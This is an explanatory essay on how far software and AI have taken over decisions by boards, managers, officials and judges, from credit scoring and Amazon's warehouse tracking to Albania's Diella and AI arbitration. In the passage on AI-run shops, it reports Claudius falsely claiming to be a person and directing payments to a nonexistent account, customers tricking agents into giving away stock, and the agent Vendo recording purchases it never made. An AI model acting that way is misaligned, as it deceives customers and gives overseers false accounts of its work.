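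The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law. SKAI nevertheless remains on the board as a pilot, according to a mid-2026 filing on the Hong Kong stock exchange that Birchall cites. Calling this a pilot doesn't answer the regulator's objection, because even in a trial a vote must be legally valid to count. If the regulator is right, SKAI is legally an adviser whose opinion the board records as a vote. The board could then still pass a resolution if enough human directors voted for it.

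The five levels of delegation don't fit a vote well. They describe a machine that works for one decision-maker, but a board decides jointly. If SKAI's vote counts, the fund has given it a share in final decisions. SKAI's influence then depends on how often the other board members are evenly divided.

Suppose a board has eight human directors and one AI, and a proposal needs five votes. The AI's vote changes the result only when the humans split four to four. If each human were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, this would happen about 27 per cent of the time. But boards usually agree. If each director instead had a 90 per cent chance of supporting the proposal, an even split would occur in fewer than one vote in 200. An AI could therefore vote on every item for years without changing an outcome. SKAI took part in its first meeting, but we can't tell from that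 whether it had any effect.

An AI may influence a board more through what it tells the directors before they vote than by voting itself, and it doesn't need a seat to do so. The British bank Lloyds said in April 2026 that it uses an AI agent to support its board, reportedly for planning agendas and for analysis before important meetings. Planning an agenda influences which questions the directors discuss. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a company that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's role. One more opinion can decide the matter when a board is deadlocked, so an AI without a vote could have more real authority than SKAI.

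Few boards have gone as far as Samruk-Kazyna. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, knows of others that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but calls this "very uncommon". Pippa Begg, whose company sells AI software to boards, expects AI to interrupt meetings and disagree with directors one day, but thinks a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap". She holds this view even though a seller would normally welcome a bigger role for its product. Company law is also an obstacle in many places, because a director must be someone a court can hold responsible.

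### Other titles and candidacies

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board with a vote on biotechnology investments. Hong Kong law did not recognise VITAL as a director, and the firm treated it as an observer. But the firm's human directors reportedly agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported the deal. That agreement gave a fairly simple program a veto in practice, although the directors could have ended the arrangement at any time.

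In 2022, the Chinese games company NetDragon made a "virtual humanoid robot" called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Despite the title, the company described it largely as a data hub and an analytical tool to support decisions, which suggests level 1 or 2. The Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company (IHC) was more cautious in 2024, when it made a system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. In June 2025, three months before Rama presented Diella, the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would similarly become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. The board and cabinet roles are also at level 1 or 2.

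Some political candidates have instead stood for office themselves and promised to be guided by an AI. Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018, promising to let AI shape policy. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as the human behind "AI Steve", a chatbot that collected voters' views. In the same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said that a chatbot called VIC would make the decisions. All three lost, and Endacott received only 179 votes.

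If Miller had won, he would have been mayor and could legally have ignored VIC. The chatbot would have had real authority only while he kept his promise, and voters could have done little if he had broken it. This arrangement avoids the rule that only humans may hold office, because it needs only the consent of the candidate and the voters. In 2025 a small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, went further and announced that an AI would be its leader after its founder resigned. A party can largely choose its own leader, but this one had no seats in the national parliament, and it said that the AI would not dictate its members' political activities.

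### Publicity or precedent?

Critics say such appointments are publicity, and for Diella the charge has a lot of support. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications in Albania, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention", so that an opposition that disputed the recent election ended up debating an avatar. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, saw the appointment as an attempt to show off innovation and modernity while Albania was negotiating to join the Union. The attention brought Diella an award before it had done any of the promised work. In February 2026 the World Governments Summit in Dubai chose it from more than 1,500 submissions for forward-looking innovation, while it was still a chatbot on a government website.

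The rival view is that these cases set precedents, whatever the motives behind them. Albania's government website shows Diella among the cabinet members. Rama has also announced 83 further assistants for members of parliament, which would attend meetings, take notes and give advice. The Lowy Institute reports that other governments in the Western Balkans are watching with curiosity and caution. People used to a virtual minister may object less when software starts to evaluate real bids. This is plausible, but there is little evidence of it yet, and the scandal at AKSHI could just as easily have made Albanians more suspicious.

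The legal precedent so far weighs against appointing AI to public office. In its first ruling on AI, Albania's court denied that a title can give software any public power. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but a government that wants to appoint an AI can no longer assume that announcing the appointment is enough. Kazakhstan's case is weaker evidence against such appointments, because the regulator objected but the AI kept its seat. A fund that controls much of the national economy can apparently leave an appointment in legal doubt for months without having to reverse it.

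The charge that these appointments are publicity therefore explains most of what has happened so far. The claim that they set a precedent is a forecast, and Albania's new procurement system will be a fair test of it. The key measure is how often officials reject the software's top-ranked bidder. If they hardly ever do, and cannot explain the rankings, Diella will have gained real authority over public money even after a court ruled that it is not a minister.

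## How much of management has been automated?

Software now does much of the routine work that managers used to do, such as scheduling shifts, assessing loan applicants and measuring how fast people work. It didn't need a formal position to take on this work. It plays a smaller part in hiring and firing, and people still set the goals of almost every company. Since firms bought their first computers, forecasters have expected software to take over much more of management than it has.

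### Two early forecasts

In their 1958 Harvard Business Review article "Management in the 1980's", Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted how computers would reorganise large industrial firms within a generation. *Management in the 2040s* (Cranswick, 2016) lists their four predictions. Planning would pass to specialists, most of whom did not exist yet. Top managers would take decisions back from their subordinates and do more of the creative work. Some middle managers would rise into the top group while others lost status. The line between the top and the middle of the firm would become sharper. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) compares the firm such forecasters imagined to an hourglass, with very few managers in the middle.

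In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Herbert Simon expected machines to be technically able to do any job in an organisation by 1985, but he treated what firms would do with them as a separate question. Langlois quotes his example in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002). Suppose computers make investment decisions a hundred times faster than executives but handle employees' grievances only ten times faster, and do both jobs as well as executives do. An hour of computer time then saves a hundred hours of executives' time if the firm spends it on investments, but only ten if it spends it on grievances. A firm with limited computer time will therefore use it for investment decisions and leave grievances to people, which economists call specialising by comparative advantage.

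The argument depends on computer time being scarce. If a firm can buy enough of it to do both tasks for less than an executive's salary, it has no reason to keep the executive to handle grievances. Comparative advantage still implies that people will find some work to do, but that work may not be in management or pay as well as management does.

Simon expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within ten years, and Langlois notes that this did not happen in the 1970s. But Langlois also finds that the essay's predictions about how people and machines would divide the work have held up remarkably well. Machines took over well-defined tasks, people moved into maintenance, design and personal service, and managers spent less of their time supervising.

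Leavitt and Whisler's predictions have a mixed record. Cranswick, a technology adviser, considers them broadly right about the concentration of influence at the top, though he thinks they described the 1990s better than the 1980s and that high interest rates also helped to remove middle managers. The number of managers is harder to reconcile with an hourglass-shaped organisation, which has a narrow middle. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, Drucker recalls that just as middle management began a twenty-year boom, experts were announcing that it would disappear by 1980. He made a similar mistake in 1988, when he forecast that the United States would lose over 60 per cent of its middle managers within a decade. Official figures in Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016) show that the number of American managers, supervisors and their support staff instead grew by 90 per cent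 between 1983 and 2014, about twice as fast as total employment.

Computers reduced management in some firms but not in others. In a review of three decades of research, Pinsonneault and Kraemer found that nineteen insurance companies had fewer levels of management after they computerised, while a shoe manufacturer cut its clerical staff by 17 per cent and increased its managers by more than 22 per cent. They attributed the difference to who made the decisions about computing and the organisation, arguing that top managers used the technology to cut middle management, while middle managers used it to add to their own numbers. The evidence for this explanation was preliminary, but the explanation fits the general point that people in power rarely automate their own jobs.

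The work done under the title of manager has also changed. A study by the sociologist Letian Zhang, summarised in OOW Section's *New Publication* (2023), found that firms in almost all sectors now expect managers to collaborate more and supervise less. Software could therefore take over much of the supervising while the number of managers kept rising.

The share of workers who manage other people may now be falling. Gusto's *The Manager Mass Exodus*, which uses the payroll company's own data, reports that it fell by 34 per cent over five years, to roughly 15 per cent in late 2024. Gusto links the sharpest part of the fall to cost-cutting when inflation and interest rates were high. AI agents that could do a manager's work hardly existed at the time, so they cannot have caused much of the fall.

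### From the loan officer to the credit score

Consumer lending is the clearest example of calculation replacing a manager's discretion. A loan officer in the 1940s interviewed the applicant, perhaps asked around town, and formed an opinion of his character. Two officers could reach opposite conclusions about the same man, and neither had to explain why. Credit scoring replaced the officer's opinion in four steps.

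1. The lender collects the records of past loans and marks each one as repaid or defaulted. The economist David Durand made an early study of this kind in 1941.
2. Statisticians work out which facts on the application form distinguish the two groups, such as missed payments or years in the same job, and give each fact a number of points.
3. They add up the points for other past borrowers and record what share of the people at each score repaid. Fair, Isaac and Company, which the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded in 1956, built a business on selling such scorecards.
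4. The lender chooses a cut-off, and refuses applicants who score below it.

The cut-off follows from the lender's profits and losses. Suppose a loan that the borrower repays earns €500 and a default costs €4,500. If the borrower will repay with probability *p*, lending makes money on average when

500*p* > 4,500(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 0.9. If 88 per cent of past borrowers with scores from 600 to 619 repaid, and 92 per cent of those from 620 to 639, the lender sets the cut-off at 620. An applicant with 615 points gets no loan, however trustworthy she seems to the officer across the desk.

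Now suppose that competition reduces the profit on a good loan to €300. The lender then needs a repayment rate of 4,500/4,800, or about 94 per cent, and refuses an applicant with 630 points who would have got a loan last month, even though nothing about her has changed. The people who choose the data, the points and the cut-off now have the discretion that the loan officer lost, and most of them never meet a borrower.

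A score that an officer may overrule is a recommendation, which is level 2. Many lenders later limited how often officers could overrule scores. Lending has reached level 4 where software approves or refuses a credit card within seconds and the applicant can only ask for a review afterwards. Some legal systems, however, restrict fully automated refusals. People still handle large and unusual loans, which have few comparable records, and decide how much risk the lender should take.

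Drucker thought that computers could not handle what people could not define, and "character" seems a good example. Lenders avoided the problem by predicting repayment instead. But a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its accounts don't show unfair refusals the way they show bad loans.

### Software as supervisor

Algorithmic management applies similar methods to a firm's own workers, and the best-known case is the ride-hailing company Uber. A traditional taxi firm had a dispatcher who assigned trips and a manager who dealt with complaints. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) describes how Uber's app did both jobs for its American drivers. The app picked a driver for each passenger and set the fare. The driver had about fifteen seconds to accept the trip, without seeing the destination. Passengers then rated the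 driver out of five, and a driver whose average fell below a local threshold, often around 4.6, could lose access to the app. Passengers therefore did much of the supervising, and the software only had to combine their ratings.

Uber's fares and matches were at level 4, because they took effect at once and drivers could complain only afterwards. The removal of drivers is harder to classify. The company has said that its staff review such cases, but in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in several removals was little more than symbolic. Uber's managers and engineers kept the power to set the commission, the thresholds and the matching rules.

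Software at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse tracked each worker's speed and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, according to a letter by a lawyer for the company. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) reported on the letter in The Verge. The system also measured "time off task", the gaps between one scanned parcel and the next. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the site for low productivity in just over a year, when the site employed roughly 2,500.

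Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, so this was level 3. The supervisor could still train a slow worker or excuse a bad week. But if the supervisor did nothing, the dismissal went ahead, whereas under the older arrangement the worker would have kept the job.

Uber and Amazon are extreme cases, and surveys give a better idea of ordinary firms. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. It asked whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The shares of firms that used at least one kind, and that used each type, were as follows.

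| Country | At least one tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The American figure of 90 per cent is the share of firms that use such software, not the share of management that it has replaced. A firm counts as a user if a program draws up its rota or merely records working hours, and the tools need not involve AI. The OECD also counts partial automation, so a rota that a manager corrects every week is in the same category as one that nobody checks. The survey gives the combined share of firms at levels 1 to 4, but not the share at each level.

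Firms are more reluctant to use management software where the consequences for workers are serious. Across the six countries surveyed, 23 per cent of firms used it to reward good performance and only 14 per cent to sanction poor performance. The United States is an exception to this caution, since more than three-quarters of managers there said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools in the survey.

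Most managers did not feel that the software had displaced them. Sixty per cent said it improved their decisions, partly because it gave them more information and autonomy. Many also said they needed more analytical skill, and 32 per cent reported a greater need for social skills such as listening and resolving conflicts. This is close to Simon's expectation that people would be left to handle grievances. But 27 per cent of those who used the tools could not follow the software's logic, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Managers who cannot follow a recommendation are poorly placed to reject it, even if they feel they have more autonomy.

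Employers may also see these tools differently from the people who work under them. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, surveyed people of working age in all 27 European Union countries in 2024 and 2025. Over 90 per cent of workers used digital devices, and the use of AI tools at work, especially chatbots, was rising rapidly. Devices and chatbots make management by software easier, but workers who use them are not necessarily managed by software.

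### When managers overrule a hiring test

If managers have information that the software lacks, firms lose something by taking away the managers' discretion. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), using data from 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a computerised test for applicants at different times in different places. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked, so the test was at level 2.

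Workers the firms hired using the test stayed about 15 per cent longer than those they hired without it, which saves a good deal of money in jobs where people leave quickly and replacements need training. The economists then looked at exceptions, such as when a manager hired a yellow applicant although a green one was available. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who made more exceptions had workers who left sooner. If managers had been making exceptions because they noticed something in the interview that the test had missed, those workers should have stayed at least as long as everyone else's.

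The managers' exceptions therefore seem to have come more from bias or error than from better information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the managers' interests or beliefs differed enough from the firm's to outweigh the value of what they knew. For instance, a manager may prefer applicants she would enjoy working with.

The result is strong evidence for jobs of this kind, but it does not extend easily to all hiring. Length of stay is simple to measure, and thousands of people do similar work in call centres. A board choosing a chief executive has few comparable cases and cannot agree so easily on what counts as success. The study also compares managers' average results, so some individual exceptions may have been wise. A firm could keep the wise ones by asking managers to justify each exception and later checking whether their reasons held up, but a firm that looked only at the average would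 probably limit all exceptions, as lenders did with loan officers.

### Shops run by AI agents

Credit scores and hiring tests each cover one decision, but an AI agent can in principle do a manager's whole job. Since 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have tried this with small shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first experiment, in which a version of the company's model Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

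Claudius lost money. It passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, promising only to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up almost all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. At one stage it claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, but that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon" because better tools could fix many of the faults.

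By December, Anthropic's second report titled *Project Vend* (2025) showed better results. Newer models ran the business, which had expanded to New York and London, and few weeks still ended in a loss. Anthropic concluded that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, because one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

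Giving Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped less. Anthropic required Cash's approval for financial decisions, and discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Cash approved roughly eight times as many requests for leniency towards customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius. They also agreed to a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

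Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. This is a principal-agent problem, in which the agent's aims differ from the principal's, and customers can exploit it. Wall Street Journal reporters talked their own AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

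Claudius was at level 4 for prices, because the prices it set applied at once and people could only correct them later. It was at level 2 for purchases, even in the second phase, because Anthropic didn't give it access to payments, so that a person would always check first. People also moved the goods and stepped in when a customer had successfully tricked Claudius.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs also opened a café in Sweden, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, says these businesses have no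 human decision-makers. But Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, and it said at the launch that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone.

That promise mattered in August, when headlines announced that Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, had fired someone. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first had to be reminded of the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna is therefore at level 2 for dismissals, one level below the software in Amazon's warehouse several years earlier. Its hiring is probably at level 3 or 4, depending on whether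 Andon Labs could stop an offer before it went out.

The shop was losing money fast and had no customers when a visitor came in September, according to the report that Slashdot links to. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. If he is right, its losses are a marketing expense and are weak evidence of whether an ordinary owner would keep such a manager. An owner who needed the income would probably have replaced Luna by now.

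Petersson says AI performs better in simpler businesses. By June he doubted that humans could do much better with a vending machine, and he guessed that AI was two years away from running something like Walmart and five from running health care. He sells the technology, and his company's own demonstration is a reason for some caution about these guesses. Before a conference, the company let about 25 Fortune journalists give orders to an agent called Vendo. The agent refused to buy firearms and was not fooled by a forged letter, but under dozens of simultaneous requests it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then bought everything the night before the event. Managers spend most of their day handling simultaneous requests, so this weakness matters more than pricing tungsten badly.

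### AI in the boardroom

Boards have delegated much less to AI than warehouses have. Birchall reports that the bank Lloyds was the first company in the FTSE 100 index of large British firms to acknowledge using an AI agent for board work. The agent helps with agendas and analysis, and directors reportedly also use it to counter their own biases. This is level 1, because the agent informs the directors and they make the decisions. On other boards, AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes, though one director asks it to argue against every acquisition that management proposes.

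In a 2026 Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49 per cent said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with humans as AI improves. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, so it gains if directors think the matter is urgent. A board can also review the question without changing anything. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, by Jørgensen (2026), who works for Board Intelligence, also cites a finding by the accounting firm Deloitte that in July 2026 nearly half of public companies had yet to formally enable or standardise the use of AI in board work.

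Although AI weakens warehouse supervisors, Jørgensen argues that it could strengthen boards, because directors have always depended on executives for their information. An uninformed board approves what management proposes, as the uninformed principal does in Aghion and Tirole's model. If AI lets directors examine the company's figures themselves, they can reject bad proposals, and real authority moves back from the executives to the board.

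This works only if directors can judge the AI's output. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors, worries that boards will rely on a tool that few of their members understand, and that boards will all end up thinking alike. A director who reads the AI's summary of a proposal and then asks the same AI for objections is relying on one source for both. If the summary leaves out a risk, the objections may well leave it out too, and the board would then depend on software instead of executives.

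## How much of judging and official decision-making has been automated?

Governments have automated much more of officials' work than of judges' work. Software now sends out speeding fines and tax assessments without an official looking at them. In courts, it supplies information, risk scores and drafts, but people still issue the rulings in contested cases. Most of the difference comes from how much discretion the decisions require. A decision that follows from a few recorded facts is easy to automate, and governments spent decades putting decisions into that form before machines could make them.

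### From parole tables to risk scores

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a method for predicting which prisoners would violate parole. He studied the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois and compared 21 facts about each, such as his offence, work record and father's nationality. A man got one point for each fact that was associated with a below-average rate of violation. In one of Burgess's tables, 1.5 per cent of the men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 76 per cent of those with four or fewer.

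A clerk could add up the points in a minute, but someone first had to supply the information about the prisoner, and some of it was opinion, such as whether his "social type" was "hobo" or "ne'er-do-well". In the 1930s Illinois hired staff to prepare such predictions for its parole board. The board was free to ignore them, so the tables were at level 1.

A rule can bind an official more tightly than a prediction does. In 1978 the American government introduced a table, usually called the grid, for deciding disability benefit claims. Until then, vocational experts had often testified at hearings about whether the claimant could find work. The grid determines this from the claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience. Someone with little education and no skills who can do only sedentary work normally counts as disabled at 50 but not at 49.

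Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back, lost her claim under the grid. An appeal court held that the government had to name specific jobs she could do, but the US Supreme Court disagreed in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). It reasoned that the number of suitable jobs in the country does not depend on who is claiming, so the government could settle that question once for all claimants. Officials still had to judge how much each claimant could lift and how long she could stand, and claimants could argue that the grid did not fit them. Although the case did not involve computers, the court accepted that a general rule may replace an official's judgement on part of a claim, and software can apply such a rule.

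Modern risk scores apply Burgess's approach to bail and sentencing, with more data and better statistics. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the rating because the company kept its method secret.

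In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a score, but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required each score to come with a written warning about the program's limits. Formally, that keeps the software at level 1, but the rule is hard to enforce because only the judge knows how much a score influenced him. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and nobody could test that claim.

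Judges can also disregard scores. Since 2011, Kentucky has required them to consider a risk score when deciding bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that this produced only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. The software seems to have had little real authority there, since judges had their own views and were free to act on them.

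### How discretion moved to system designers

Officials outside the courts have lost more of their discretion. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described how this happens in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). Speeding fines illustrate the three stages they identified:

1. Street level: a police officer stops a driver, listens to her excuse and decides whether to fine her.
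2. Screen level: an official types the facts into a computer form, which limits the decisions he can make.
3. System level: a camera photographs the car, and software reads the number plate, looks up the owner and sends the fine. People deal only with objections and with the system itself.

At the system level, the officer's discretion passes to the people who design the software, as the loan officer's did in credit scoring. Suppose the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour and the designers can set the camera to react at 54 or at 56. If 300 drivers a day pass at 54 or 55, choosing the lower threshold produces 300 more fines a day. A lenient police officer could never have affected so many people, and drivers at least knew who he was.

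Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in this, because software treats like cases alike and cannot be bribed or persuaded to let off a neighbour. But it also fines a driver rushing someone to hospital, unless its designers planned for such cases. The driver can only object afterwards, which makes the fine a level 4 decision. Their larger worry was constitutional. Parliament passes a law in general terms, and designers then turn it into exact conditions without a vote and usually without publicity. They suggested that governments publish the decision trees and checklists in their systems so that outsiders could examine them.

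Germany has gone a long way towards automating taxation. Since 2017 its law has allowed a tax office to issue an assessment with no official involved. A filter first checks the return for signs of risk. If it finds none, the software calculates the tax and issues the assessment, and the taxpayer has a month to object. Officials examine the returns that the filter flags and a random sample of the others. Taxpayers can also use a free-text field to ask for a person to look at their return, for example if their case is unusual.

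German administrative law allows fully automated decisions only where a statute permits them and officials have no discretion or room for judgement. But people still exercise discretion when they choose which tax claims the filter flags for checking. If it flags home-office claims only above €1,000, an invented claim for €950 will usually pass. The law also lets the authorities keep the filter's details secret where publishing them would endanger uniform and lawful taxation. This is reasonable, since tax evaders would study the details closely, but it rules out the publicity that Bovens and Zouridis wanted. A badly chosen rule can also do great harm before anyone corrects it, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe.

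### Does software judge better than judges?

Bail is a good place to compare software with judges because bail decisions are largely predictions. Under New York law, judges had to consider whether a defendant would return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues used the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict who would fail to appear, using the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

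A defendant held in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows whether he would have missed it if released. Lenders likewise don't know whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. The researchers dealt with this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who received similar cases because the courts assigned them more or less at random. For example, if a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers let the program pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then count how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear. They know what happened to all 80 because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of these 80 failed to appear than of the strict judge's 80, the program was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to jail.

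Kleinberg and his colleagues estimated that the program could jail the same number of people as the judges did and cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more failures to appear. It could do so while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants among those in jail. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear.

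These figures come from a simulation in which the program's decisions were always final. Kentucky's experience suggests that real judges would often overrule it. Judges may also have had good reasons that the records do not show, such as a defendant's sick child. But those reasons are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, which is strong evidence that software predicts this outcome better than judges do. It is much weaker evidence about sentencing, which depends partly on how much punishment someone deserves.

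Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a task closer to the core of a judge's work. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave it a mock appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already used to test 31 American federal judges. The appeal had four versions, in which the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it, and the file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically. Of these two factors, only precedent should have affected the ruling under the law.

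The human judges' decisions depended on how sympathetic the defendant was, and precedent made little difference. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that it was a formalist, meaning a judge who only applies the rules.

Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, found an even larger gap. It repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided an ordinary car accident case that depended on which state's law applied. The newer model GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, whereas the judges had done so in 52 per cent of cases.

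Whether this makes the models better judges depends on what judges should do. The results reflect poorly on the human judges if the job is to apply the law as it stands, but they are less impressive if sympathy should correct for harsh rules. The experiments also left out much of what judges do, such as hearing witnesses, and the judges knew that no real person would suffer from a mistake. More importantly, a case has a legally correct answer only if the law settles it, so agreement with the law cannot measure success where judges have real discretion.

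### What arbitrators and courts use now

The most advanced system with a public description works outside the courts. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept the decision, called an award, of a private arbitrator. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties that can be settled from documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. According to AAA-ICDR's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published by the association and its international division, a case goes through four steps:

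1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises what each party has submitted, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The AI analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the documents.
4. A human arbitrator whom the association has trained reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

The association trained the system on its own past construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to the law firm Gowling WLG, and on further examples labelled by experts. The restriction to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Losing parties often feel that the arbitrator never understood their case, according to a talk about the system reported by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The second step lets parties correct a misunderstanding before it affects the result. But they check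 only the summaries, and the legal reasoning that follows may be wrong even if a summary is accurate.

*The AI Arbitrator*, by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, calls the system a supervised workflow and denies that it is a robot judge. That is right about formal authority, since a person issues the award, which puts the system at level 2. AAA-ICDR's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, advertises both "100% human judgment" and cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent. These claims are in tension because much of the saving presumably comes from work that the human arbitrator no longer does. An arbitrator who redid the whole analysis would save the parties very little. As with Diella's rankings, the test of how much the humans decide is how often they change who wins.

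The service now also covers some commercial disputes. In some countries the association could not drop the human arbitrator even if both parties wanted it to. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator.

In July 2026, Abu Dhabi's Judicial Department discussed plans for an AI platform that would cover every stage of a court case, under full human supervision. The first phase was due that September, with the rest to follow over 18 months, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether the first phase began on time. If it did, the rollout should end in about March 2028.

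The department has already automated some judicial orders. Its systems cancel travel bans and remove arrest warrants as soon as someone pays a fine, without direct human intervention, according to Gulf News' *New digital systems automate prosecutions, travel bans and enforcement procedures*. These orders have serious consequences but require no discretion, because the person has either paid or not. Most people would also rather have a computer remove a warrant the same day than wait until the next week for a clerk to do it. The same systems can open enforcement files in tenancy disputes, where a mistake could cost the other party money.

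Judges in the United Arab Emirates, which includes Abu Dhabi, otherwise made limited use of AI as of March 2026, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026). An Abu Dhabi program copies the names of the accused and the charges into draft judgments. The Judicial Department was also working on automatic drafts for minor criminal cases that end because the victim has settled or withdrawn the complaint. Rasheed's *No papers, no documents, no lawyers* describes a more ambitious system that the country's Ministry of Justice demonstrated at a technology fair in 2025. In the simulated court, AI writes a suggested judgment from the facts of the case, and the judge may edit it or write another. That would be level 2 for ordinary cases, but so far the ministry has only demonstrated it.

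China's courts have used such tools for longer and on a larger scale. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, barred AI from replacing judges, however far the technology advances, and allowed judges to use its output only for reference. Officials still repeat the principle. China Daily's *Experts stress key role of AI in judicial field* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Wu Jinshui, the president of a Shanghai court, described a system that gives judges recommendations and real-time alerts, and said that AI should never replace judges in making decisions.

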